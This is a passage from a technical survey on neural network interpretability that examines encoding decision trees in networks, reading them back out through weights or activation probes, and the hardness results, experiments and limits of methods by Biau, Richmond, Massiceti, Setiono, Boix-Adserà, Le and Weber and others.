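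Biau and colleagues write that the sparse version "retains some degree of interpretability", but they measured only prediction error. The tolerance limit suggests that the fully connected version retains much less. A leaf unit in that version can receive input from up to 1,890 tests across all 30 trees, which lowers the limit to less than 0.0003 per weight. They trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, and its first step typically changes each weight by about that much. In the worst case, a single step could stop a leaf unit from working as an AND.

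Their leaf units were also far from acting as switches at the start. Each unit outputs tanh(u), where u is the total. At the correct leaf, u is 0.5, so the unit outputs only 0.46 instead of 1, while a leaf with one wrong answer on its path outputs −0.91. Biau and colleagues chose this gentle slope because it lets a stronger training signal reach the tests.

### Do the weights stay sparse?

Lutz, Arnould and colleagues (2022) examined the weights directly in *Sparse Tree-based Initialization for Neural Networks*. They set the first two layers of a network from a forest or boosted trees, started the later layers at random, and then trained the whole network. On a housing dataset, starting from boosted trees reduced the network's squared error from 0.258 to 0.206, about the same as the 0.208 of the boosted trees alone.

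They then plotted histograms of the weights before and after training. In the networks that started from trees, the first two layers stayed sparse. In those that started at random, the weights in these layers ended up clustered around zero in a bell-shaped distribution.

This is encouraging for reading a tree back, but a histogram doesn't show where each weight is. If one weight fell from 1 to 0 and another rose from 0 to 1, the histogram would look the same even though the path had changed. Small changes can also be hard to see in the tall bar at zero. For example, 2,000 changes of 0.001 add up to 2, four times the tolerance limit. Lutz and colleagues did not try to reconstruct the trees. A reconstruction would have lacked the leaf values anyway, because the layers after the leaf units started with random weights.

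Even less of the tree can be read from the starting weights of DJINN, the method of Humbird and colleagues, because they don't include the tree's thresholds. But one experiment shows that the position of the non-zero weights matters. On California housing data, the squared error was 0.233 with DJINN's starting weights, 0.247 with random weights on every connection, and 0.270 with the same number of non-zero weights as DJINN in random positions. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't explain DJINN's lower error. On the classification datasets, the choice of starting weights made no significant difference. Humbird and colleagues report training loss and accuracy, but not whether the tree's paths survived training.

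### Converting a trained network back into a forest

Richmond and colleagues did try to convert a trained network back into decision forests. They started with a stack of forests for labeling every pixel of an image, in which each forest after the first also receives the previous one's predictions. They converted the stack into a convolutional network, trained only the connections already present in the trees, and converted the network back.

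The direct method reads each threshold as −β/w and each leaf value from the output weights. It assumes that only one leaf unit per tree fires for each input, but several may fire after training. Suppose an input belongs to leaf B of the example tree, and the trained units for B and C output 0.7 and 0.3. The network outputs 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 = 23, but the direct method gives leaf B a value of 20.

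A second method runs the training data through the network and stores in each leaf the average output for the inputs that reach it. If a second input in leaf B produces 0.9 and 0.1, the network outputs 21 for it, and the average stored in leaf B becomes 22. This corrects some of the error, but it requires the training data as well as the weights.

| Score (1 is perfect) | Body parts in depth images | Segments of zebrafish embryos |
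|---|---|---|
| Original forests | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Trained network | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Forests from direct reading | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Forests with averaged leaf values | 0.85 | 0.63 |

Forests read directly from the weights were worse than the original forests. Averaging kept a third of the network's improvement on body parts and half on zebrafish. The rest of the improvement depended on combinations of leaf units that a tree with one constant per leaf cannot express.

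Richmond and colleagues also propose a design that avoids this loss by encoding a soft tree. Two units per test output the logarithms of the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Each leaf unit adds the logarithms along its path and exponentiates the sum, which multiplies the probabilities. If the example tree's three tests have "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, leaf C gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. As long as the path weights stay fixed, the network remains a soft tree throughout training, so we can read it exactly. However, every input reaches every leaf to some degree, so no single path explains a prediction.

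Massiceti, Krull and colleagues (2016), in *Random Forests versus Neural Networks*, varied how much of the tree training could change. Their networks estimated a camera's position from an image, and each one came from a forest of five trees with about 37,000 leaves per tree. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 5 centimeters and 5 degrees:

| What training could change | Conversion back to a forest | Correct | Correct, with robust averaging in training |
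|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf values | exact | 61.3% | 62.0% |
| Leaf values and thresholds | approximate | 36.7% | 60.4% |
| Leaf values, thresholds and path weights | not possible | 50.5% | 39.6% |

The original forest scored 62.6%, so none of this training improved on it. Robust averaging combines the five trees' predictions while discounting outliers. When it was used, moving the thresholds barely lowered the score, but changing the path weights as well lowered it substantially. Massiceti and colleagues suspect that networks with so much freedom are hard to optimize from this starting point. They do not report how accurate the approximate conversion is.

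Both teams wanted to convert their networks back into forests mainly for speed. In Massiceti and colleagues' tests, a forest processed an image in 100 to 150 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while the equivalent network took five to seven minutes on a GPU. Five trees with 37,000 leaves each are too large for a person to read, so even an exact conversion would not have made these models understandable.

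### Keeping the connections but not the tests

A network can keep a tree's connections but no longer encode the tree. In *Symbolic Branch Networks*, Rodríguez-Salas (2025) gives each path in the tree a hidden unit and connects that unit to the inputs the path tests and to the classes at the end of the path. A mask prevents training from adding connections.

Rodríguez-Salas compared three versions with XGBoost on 28 datasets:

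| Weights that training could change | Better than XGBoost | Worse | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither set | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Input-to-path only | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| Both sets | 16 | 8 | 4 |

According to Rodríguez-Salas, the units no longer correspond to tree paths once both sets of weights can change, but freezing the path-to-class weights preserves the units' meaning. This claim is based on the design, since Rodríguez-Salas deliberately does not score interpretability.

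The argument is weaker than it looks, because the network never contains the tree's thresholds. The starting weight on an input depends only on the tree and on whether the path uses that input. The units for two paths that test the same inputs therefore start with identical input weights, even if the paths split at the root. We can tell from such a unit which inputs its path used, but not which values of those inputs lead down the path. Also, nothing makes the unit switch on only for examples that follow its path.

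### Pruning before reading

One can also try to create a sparse network rather than preserve one. Rudy Setiono worked on this in the 1990s, including with Wee Kheng Leow on converting between trees and networks (*On mapping decision trees and neural networks*, Setiono and Leow, 1999). *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting* (Setiono, 1997) describes a method that removes connections from a trained network until, ideally, each hidden unit has only a few inputs. The method then generates rules for how those inputs produce each of the unit's activation values.

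The number of inputs matters because a unit with three yes/no inputs has eight possible cases, which a person can list, while a unit with 20 has more than a million. If a unit still has too many inputs after pruning, Setiono trains a small new network to predict the unit's activation values, then prunes that network too. This repeats until every unit has few inputs. On data from molecular biology and signal processing, the method produced fairly compact and accurate rules. But when new networks are used, some of the rules describe those networks, which only approximate units of the original.

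*A connectionist approach to generating oblique decision trees* (1999) describes a related method that builds a tree from the hidden activations and then rewrites those activations in terms of the original inputs, which turns each test into an oblique split. The paper reports that the trees kept the network's high accuracy and were smaller and more accurate than ordinary axis-aligned trees. The method takes its tests from the weights but uses a tree-fitting step to order them.

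### Why a random start leaves little to read

Reading a tree directly from the weights requires a known layout, sparse weights, and units that output values close to 0 or 1. Some designs, such as DTSemNet, guarantee much of this by fixing the path weights in advance, so training can change only the tests. Ordinary training from random weights does not ensure any of these properties, because the loss depends only on the network's outputs.

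The first problem is that the tests need not be in one layer and the leaves in the next. A test may appear in any layer, in several, or in none. Even in the gated networks, where every gate is a straight split, only the root could be read from the weights without retraining.

The bell-shaped histograms of Lutz and colleagues have no gap between weights that matter and weights that don't, so any cutoff for making the network sparse by rounding small weights to zero is arbitrary. Rounding can also be harmful, since 1,000 weights of 0.01 can together contribute 10 to a unit's total.

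Finally, most networks today use ReLUs or similar units, which have no upper limit. For example, suppose a unit computes ReLU(h1 + h2 − 0.5), where h1 and h2 are each exactly 1 (yes) or 0 (no). It outputs 0.5 when one answer is yes and 1.5 when both are, so it computes neither an AND nor an OR, even though its two positive weights would mean "h1 and h2" in a two-layer encoding. Its role depends on how the next layer uses those two values.

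## Recovering a tree by probing for its path indicators

When the weights have no readable layout, we can still run the network and study its outputs and activations.

### Why outputs alone are not enough

Each run of the network is a query, and the answers to enough queries may reveal a tree. With yes/no inputs, finding the tree is easy when the output depends on only a few variables. Suppose two inputs give different outputs. We take the first input and switch half of the variables on which they differ to their values in the second. The new input's output must differ from that of at least one of the original two, so we repeat the step with that pair, which differs on only about half as many variables. With 100 variables, about seven queries find one that affects the output. Once we know all k such variables, 2^k queries give the complete table of outputs. Boix-Adserà uses a known algorithm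 of this kind as a warm-up.

The table soon becomes too large. It has eight rows for a tree with three tests, 32,768 for a complete tree of depth 4 with 15 different tests, and more than two billion for a complete tree of depth 5 with 31 different tests.

A fast method for all trees probably doesn't exist. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, proved that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, so a fast method would also solve a large family of problems that most researchers believe have no fast solution. This holds even if the method can use queries as well as random examples from any distribution, and even if its tree can be wrong on a small fixed share of the inputs.

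The proof by Koch and colleagues turns a graph into a function with one yes/no variable per vertex. The output is 1 when exactly two variables are 1 and an edge joins those two vertices. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that touches every edge. If every vertex in a cover is 0, the output must be 0, so a tree that tests the cover first can stop there when all its vertices are 0. In the path v1–v2–v3, v2 is a cover by itself. A tree that tests v2 first needs five leaves, while one that starts with v1 or v3 needs at least six. Koch and colleagues prove that, for an enlarged version of this function, the size of the smallest tree determines whether the graph has a small cover. Deciding whether a graph has a small cover is a standard NP-hard problem.

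The problem is still hard when the weights are known. The proof still works if the method is given a full description of the function, even as a decision tree, so finding the smallest tree equivalent to a given one is NP-hard too. Because we can quickly convert any given tree into a two-layer encoding, a fast way to find the smallest tree from a network's weights would also solve that problem.

Accepting a somewhat larger tree doesn't help much either. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) proved in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* that finding a tree within any constant factor of the smallest size is still NP-hard. They start with functions for which it is hard to find even a tree slightly larger than the smallest, and take the XOR of several independent copies. If the gap for one copy is a factor of 1.01, the gap for 70 copies is a factor of 1.01^70, or about 2.

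These results allow an unfavorable distribution of inputs. For uniformly random inputs, *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gave a query algorithm that takes about n^(log log n) steps for n variables. The previous best took about n^(log n). For 65,536 variables, the exponents are 4 and 16, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors. The same researchers asked for a polynomial-time algorithm in *Open Problem* (2022), and *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) still relied on their almost-polynomial one.

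The hard part is producing a tree. According to *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025), an algorithm with queries and uniform inputs can learn a polynomial-size tree's function in polynomial time if its output does not have to be a tree.

### From short ANDs to a tree

Boix-Adserà's algorithm also uses the hidden activations. It assumes that every path indicator of the tree is linearly readable, as in both encodings, and that the inputs and the output are yes/no values. It has five steps:

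1. Start with the empty AND, which is true for every input.
2. Fit a linear probe to each AND of the current length, using random inputs. An AND passes if the probe's error is small enough.
3. Extend each AND that passed by one literal, in every possible way, and return to step 2. Stop when the ANDs are as long as the tree is deep.
4. For every AND generated so far, estimate how often it is true while the network outputs 1, and how often it is true while the network outputs 0.
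5. Use these numbers to assemble the best tree whose paths are all among the generated ANDs.

The search can grow ANDs one literal at a time because every part of a path that starts at the root is also a path. If the tree contains "a and b and c" in that order, it also contains "a" and "a and b". All of these are readable, so the search keeps them with high probability.

In the example tree, let a, b and c be independent yes/no inputs, and let leaves A, B, C and D hold 0, 1, 0 and 1. If the network has one hidden unit per leaf, a weighted sum of these units can take any value at each leaf, but that value is the same for every input in the leaf. The literal b is true for half of the inputs in leaf A, so the best value there is 0.5. This gives a squared error of 0.25 on half of all inputs, or 0.125 overall.

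| Length | ANDs | Smallest squared error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a; not a | 0 | pass |
| 1 | b; not b | 0.125 | fail |
| 1 | c; not c | 0.1875 | fail |
| 2 | a and b; a and not b | 0 | pass |
| 2 | a and c; a and not c | 0.0625 | fail |
| 2 | "not a" with any literal of b or c | 0.125 | fail |

An AND of length i passes if its error is at most 2^(−i−3) and fails if its error is 2^(−i−2) or more, so the cutoffs for failure are 0.125 for one literal and 0.0625 for two. The search extends each of the two ANDs of length 2 that passed, once by adding "c" and once by adding "not c". The four resulting ANDs go straight to step 4.

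Step 4 gives each AND a value:

```
value = (share of inputs where the AND is true and the output is 1)
      − (share of inputs where the AND is true and the output is 0)
```

If we end a path with a leaf and give it the more common output, the leaf's score is the value without its sign. A tree's score is the sum over its leaves, and it agrees with the network on a share (1 + score)/2 of the inputs. The assembly step is a dynamic program that works from long ANDs to short ones. At each AND, it compares the score of a leaf with the best total from splitting on another variable:

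| AND | Score as a leaf | Best score after a split | Split on |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0 | 1/4 | c |
| a | 1/4 | 1/2 | b |
| empty (the root) | 1/4 | 1 | a |

The full tree agrees with the network on every input, so it scores 1, while always answering 0 scores only 0.625. The real program also tracks the number of nodes, so it can find the best tree of a given size.

In this example, another tree does equally well. It tests a, then c, and tests b only if c is false. Its nodes "a and c" and "a and not c" failed the probe, but step 5 can still use them because it can use every generated AND. The program may therefore return a tree whose paths are not all readable in the network.

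### What the theorem guarantees

Boix-Adserà proves that the algorithm works if the network computes a decision tree exactly and each path indicator can be read from the activations with a weight vector of norm at most τ. With high probability, it returns a tree that is no larger or deeper than the original and disagrees with the network on at most a fraction ε of inputs. When inputs are uniformly distributed, the running time is polynomial in the number of input variables, the number of neurons, the tree's size, 1/ε, τ and the maximum norm of the activation vector.

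For other distributions, the running time can also grow exponentially with the tree's depth. With uniform inputs, a node at depth k receives only 1/2^k of them, so the search can stop early. For a tree with 1,024 leaves and ε = 1%, 17 levels are enough. At most 1,024 branches continue below that depth, and each receives 1/131,072 of the inputs, so together they receive at most about 0.8%, which is less than ε. Under another distribution, one very deep leaf might receive half of the inputs, so the search has to reach it.

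In the theorem's version of the algorithm, the probes use uniformly random inputs, even if the data come from another distribution. The path indicators must therefore be readable on inputs that may look nothing like the training data.

The theorem doesn't contradict the hardness results. In the graph function above, changing any one variable turns an output of 1 into 0, so some path has to test every vertex. A running time exponential in depth is no improvement for such a tree. The theorem also assumes that the small tree's paths are readable, which need not hold in the hardness proof. If we encode a large tree, its paths are readable, but those of a smaller equivalent tree may not be.

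### How many ANDs can be readable at once

The search is fast only if few ANDs pass each round. Boix-Adserà therefore proves a lemma that limits how many ANDs of length k can be readable on uniform inputs:

```
number of ANDs ≤ 2^(3k+4) × τ² × (average squared length of the activations)
```

The limit does not depend on the number of inputs. For five literals, τ = 2 and activations of length 1, it is about 2.1 million. With 100 inputs there are 2.4 billion possible five-literal ANDs, and with 1,000 inputs there are about 264 trillion.

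We can derive such a limit for exact readouts as follows. With inputs coded as +1 and −1, an AND of k literals contains the product of its k variables with a coefficient of size 1/2^k. A weighted sum of the activations can contain that product only if the activations correlate with it. Since the weight vector has length at most τ, the vector of these correlations must have length at least 1/(2^k·τ). Products of different sets of variables are uncorrelated, so the squared lengths of their correlation vectors add up to at most the average squared length of the activations. Each set contributes at least 1/(4^k·τ²) to this sum, so the number of sets is at most 4^k·τ² times that average. Each set gives 2^k ANDs, depending on which variables are negated, so the number of ANDs is at most 8^k·τ² times the average. Boix-Adserà's limit is 16 times larger, which allows for small errors in the readouts.

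The error tolerance has to shrink as ANDs get longer, because long ANDs are rarely true. An AND of five literals is true for 1 input in 32, so always guessing 1/32 gives a squared error of only 0.030. With a fixed tolerance of 0.05, every five-literal AND would pass in any network. The lemma requires an error of at most 2^(−k−2) for an AND of k literals, which is 0.0078 for five literals.

| Literals | Constant guess | Best weighted sum of the raw inputs | Tolerance in the lemma | Tolerance in its proof |
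|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.188 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0039 |
| 3 | 0.109 | 0.0625 | 0.031 | 0.00098 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.016 | 0.00024 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.0078 | 0.00006 |

The tolerance in the lemma is slightly too loose. Suppose the activations are the constant 1 and 100 inputs coded as +1 and −1. The AND of x and y is ¼ + ¼x + ¼y + ¼xy. Dropping the last term leaves a weighted sum of activations with a squared error of 1/16, which is exactly the lemma's tolerance for two literals. All 19,800 two-literal ANDs can be approximated this well, which is more than the lemma's limit of 2^10 × 3/16 × 101 = 19,392 for these activations. The proof in the appendix uses the smaller tolerance 2^(−2k−4), which fixes the problem. The probes then need more samples, but the running time remains polynomial in the same quantities, so the theorem still holds.

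### Recovering random trees

Boix-Adserà tested the method on random trees of depth 2 to 5 with 100 yes/no inputs, using five trees for each depth. A five-layer residual network (one with skip connections) learned each tree from 100,000 random examples, or from a million at depth 5. The search then tried to recover the tree from the network:

| Depth | ANDs kept per level | Agreement with the true tree, five runs | Average number of probes | Share of possible probes |
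|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1.00 in all | 2,141 | 11% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.87 to 1.00 | 4,090 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 50 | 1.00 in all | 18,341 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 10 | 0.74 to 0.88 | 6,023 | 0.009% |
| 4 | 200 | 1.00 in all | 93,519 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 50 | 0.81 to 0.91 | 37,413 | 0.0015% |
| 5 | 200 | 0.94 to 1.00 | 131,617 | 0.005% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.97 to 1.00 | 539,362 | 0.02% |

In the last row, four of the five trees reached 1.00. The fifth reached 0.97, which is consistent with one wrong leaf, since a leaf at depth 5 handles about 3% of the inputs.

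These experiments used a simpler probe than the theorem's. Boix-Adserà fitted each probe to 1,000 samples for 100 steps, measured its error on 10,000 others, and kept the k ANDs with the lowest errors. The probe's weights could be any length. The search also had no error tolerance, so it always kept k ANDs, even if none could be read accurately. Its success shows that the right ANDs ranked fairly high, but not that the network met the theorem's assumption. The results include the recovered trees' accuracy and the number of probes, but not the probes' errors.

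The ranking must also have often placed other ANDs above the true paths, because agreement was only 0.81 to 0.91 even with 50 ANDs kept per level. A tree of depth 5 has at most 16 paths of length 4 and fewer of each shorter length, so 50 would have been more than enough if the true paths had always ranked first.

It is also unclear how much the activations contributed. The runs that kept 200 ANDs at depth 2 kept every literal and probed every possible AND, so the assembly step could have found those trees from outputs alone. Up to depth 4, a tree depends on at most 15 variables, few enough to write out the complete truth table. Boix-Adserà does not report a useful comparison, the same search with ANDs ranked by how well they predict the network's output. Many small random trees probably have enough informative short ANDs for that search to work.

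### Readable does not mean used

The network may not use an AND even if a probe can read it accurately. Suppose we change leaf D's value in the example tree from 40 to 30, so that it equals leaf C's, and keep separate hidden units for the two leaves. A probe can still read "a and b and c" perfectly from D's unit. But if we turn D's unit off and C's on, the output stays at 30, because the network computes the answer to the last test but doesn't use it.

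Training can also make unrelated ANDs readable. Reviewing earlier theory, Boix-Adserà describes networks that, after learning one function of a few variables, can represent every other function of those variables with weights of moderate length. A network that has learned a tree on a, b and c may therefore make "b and c" readable even if no path in the tree contains it. This may help explain why wrong ANDs ranked so high, although the experiments don't identify which ones did.

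The tree experiments don't include an untrained network, which would be a natural control. The earlier result about layers with random weights doesn't apply directly, because these inputs are on half the time, but weighted sums of the raw inputs already beat a constant guess. According to Boix-Adserà's review, some functions of a few variables require much longer weights before training than after it. Comparing both the errors and the weight lengths would show what training added. The difference should appear in the weight length, which the practical probe doesn't limit.

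A causal test would change the activations instead of only reading them. We could shift them along the probe's weight vector until the readout for "a and b" changes from 1 to 0, then check whether the output changes to the value on the other branch. Boix-Adserà's review describes similar edits used to remove a concept from a model or to control an image generator, but the tree experiments do not include any. Even a successful test might not identify a single tree, since Méloux and colleagues found two different algorithms that passed such a test in the same network.

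The experiments also cover only favorable data. The inputs were independent coin flips, each possible test was already an input, and a small tree generated every label. With real-valued inputs, the search would first need a list of candidate tests, such as x1 > 5 and x1 > 8. These tests are not independent, so the lemma would not apply directly. Boix-Adserà doesn't expect the method to work for every network. Many networks compute functions that no small tree can match, and decision trees are "almost certainly insufficient" for large language models, in part because those models memorize so much information.

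### Extending the method to graph algorithms

Some functions need a very large tree even though they can be computed by repeating a simple rule. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (Le and Weber, 2026) studies algorithms in which each vertex of a graph holds one bit and updates it over several rounds. A small decision tree determines each update from the previous bits and the graph's edges, and the output is one vertex's final bit.

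One such algorithm checks whether a path of at most two edges joins vertices 1 and n. Le and Weber prove that a single decision tree for this task needs exponentially many leaves. Suppose the only possible edges are the direct one and those on the n − 2 two-step routes. A leaf with output 0 has to rule out the direct edge and at least one edge on each route, so it covers at most 1/2^(n−1) of these graphs. The correct output is 0 for ½·(3/4)^(n−2) of them. The tree therefore needs at least (3/2)^(n−2) leaves, or about 280 million for 50 vertices.

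Le and Weber instead recover the small tree inside the loop. The result is a graph neural network, in which vertices repeatedly update their values using their neighbors' values. For every path in the small tree, they run the whole algorithm with that path's AND as the update rule, and assume the final result can be read linearly from the original network. They then grow ANDs one literal at a time, as before.

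Their theorem shows that a polynomial number of samples is enough, but the running time is polynomial in 2^(nrl), where n is the number of vertices, r the depth of the small tree and l the number of rounds. With six vertices, depth 5 and six rounds, that quantity is 2^180. Le and Weber acknowledge that the method is efficient only for a fixed number of vertices, a constant number of rounds and shallow trees. Unrolling the loop into one large tree would raise the quantity to 2^(r^l), or 2^15,625.

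They tested the method on graphs with six vertices and six rounds, using a five-layer residual network with 1,000 neurons per layer. Each vertex had its own random tree:

| Depth | Original network's accuracy | Probe error | Probe error with weight length at most 0.001 | Recovered algorithm's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0.206 | 1.94 | 74–76% |
| 3 | 100% | 0.330 | 1.27 | 90–91% |
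| 4 | 88–89% | 0.097 | 0.469 | 63–68% |
| 5 | 78–79% | 0.060 | 0.218 | 66–69% |

Le and Weber treat a low error with short weights as evidence for their assumption, but these errors are not low. If they are average squared errors, as the training method suggests, always guessing 0.5 would give 0.25 for any yes/no feature, which is better than the 0.330 at depth 3. Setting all weights to zero would give at most 1, so the errors of 1.94 and 1.27 suggest that the fitting failed. The errors are lower at depths 4 and 5, but a constant guess probably does better there too, because long ANDs are rarely true. Le and Weber do not report the error of a constant guess or of probes on an untrained network.

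Keeping more ANDs barely improved the recovered algorithms. At depth 2, the largest search probed all 1,734 candidates, so the level-by-level search dropped nothing, yet accuracy reached only 76%. The loss came from the assembly step. An exact calculation there was too large even for six vertices, so the program kept a limited number of ANDs and built two candidate trees per vertex at depth 2 and one at depth 3. The recovered algorithm was about 90% accurate at depth 3, but we don't know how accurate it would be to always give the more common answer, so we can't tell how much of the rule it captured.

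### Looking for hidden experts in language models

The general strategy is to guess that a trained network has a certain structure, then distill it into a model that has that structure by design. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adserà, 2025) applies this strategy to language models, with a mixture of experts in place of a decision tree. A mixture of experts contains many small networks and a router that selects a few of them for each input. Boix-Adserà hypothesizes that ordinary feedforward layers in language models approximately do the same without being designed to.

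Boix-Adserà recorded the inputs to the middle feedforward layer of three small language models, Pythia-70M, Gemma-270M and Pythia-410M, on about four million tokens (pieces of text) from Wikipedia. Boix-Adserà then trained two kinds of models to imitate each layer. One was a smaller ordinary layer, and the other was a mixture of 10,000 or 100,000 single-neuron experts plus a small shared part that was always active. With the same number of active neurons, the mixture imitated the layer more accurately. For Gemma-270M and Pythia-410M, it sometimes matched the ordinary layer's accuracy with one-eighth as many active neurons.

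As a control, Boix-Adserà repeated the test with random Gaussian inputs that had the same mean and covariance as the real ones, and the mixtures had almost no advantage. The structure therefore depends on the inputs that normally reach the layer, not on the weights alone. The control kept the trained weights, so it doesn't show how well a mixture would imitate a layer with random weights on the real inputs.

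Such a layer might also do well, according to one of the paper's own theorems. If each input is a combination of a few vectors from a large, nearly perpendicular collection, a sparse mixture can approximate any linear function, even the identity, which returns its input unchanged and selects nothing. Researchers have found roughly this structure in language models. A mixture's success may therefore depend more on the layer's inputs than on what the layer does with them.
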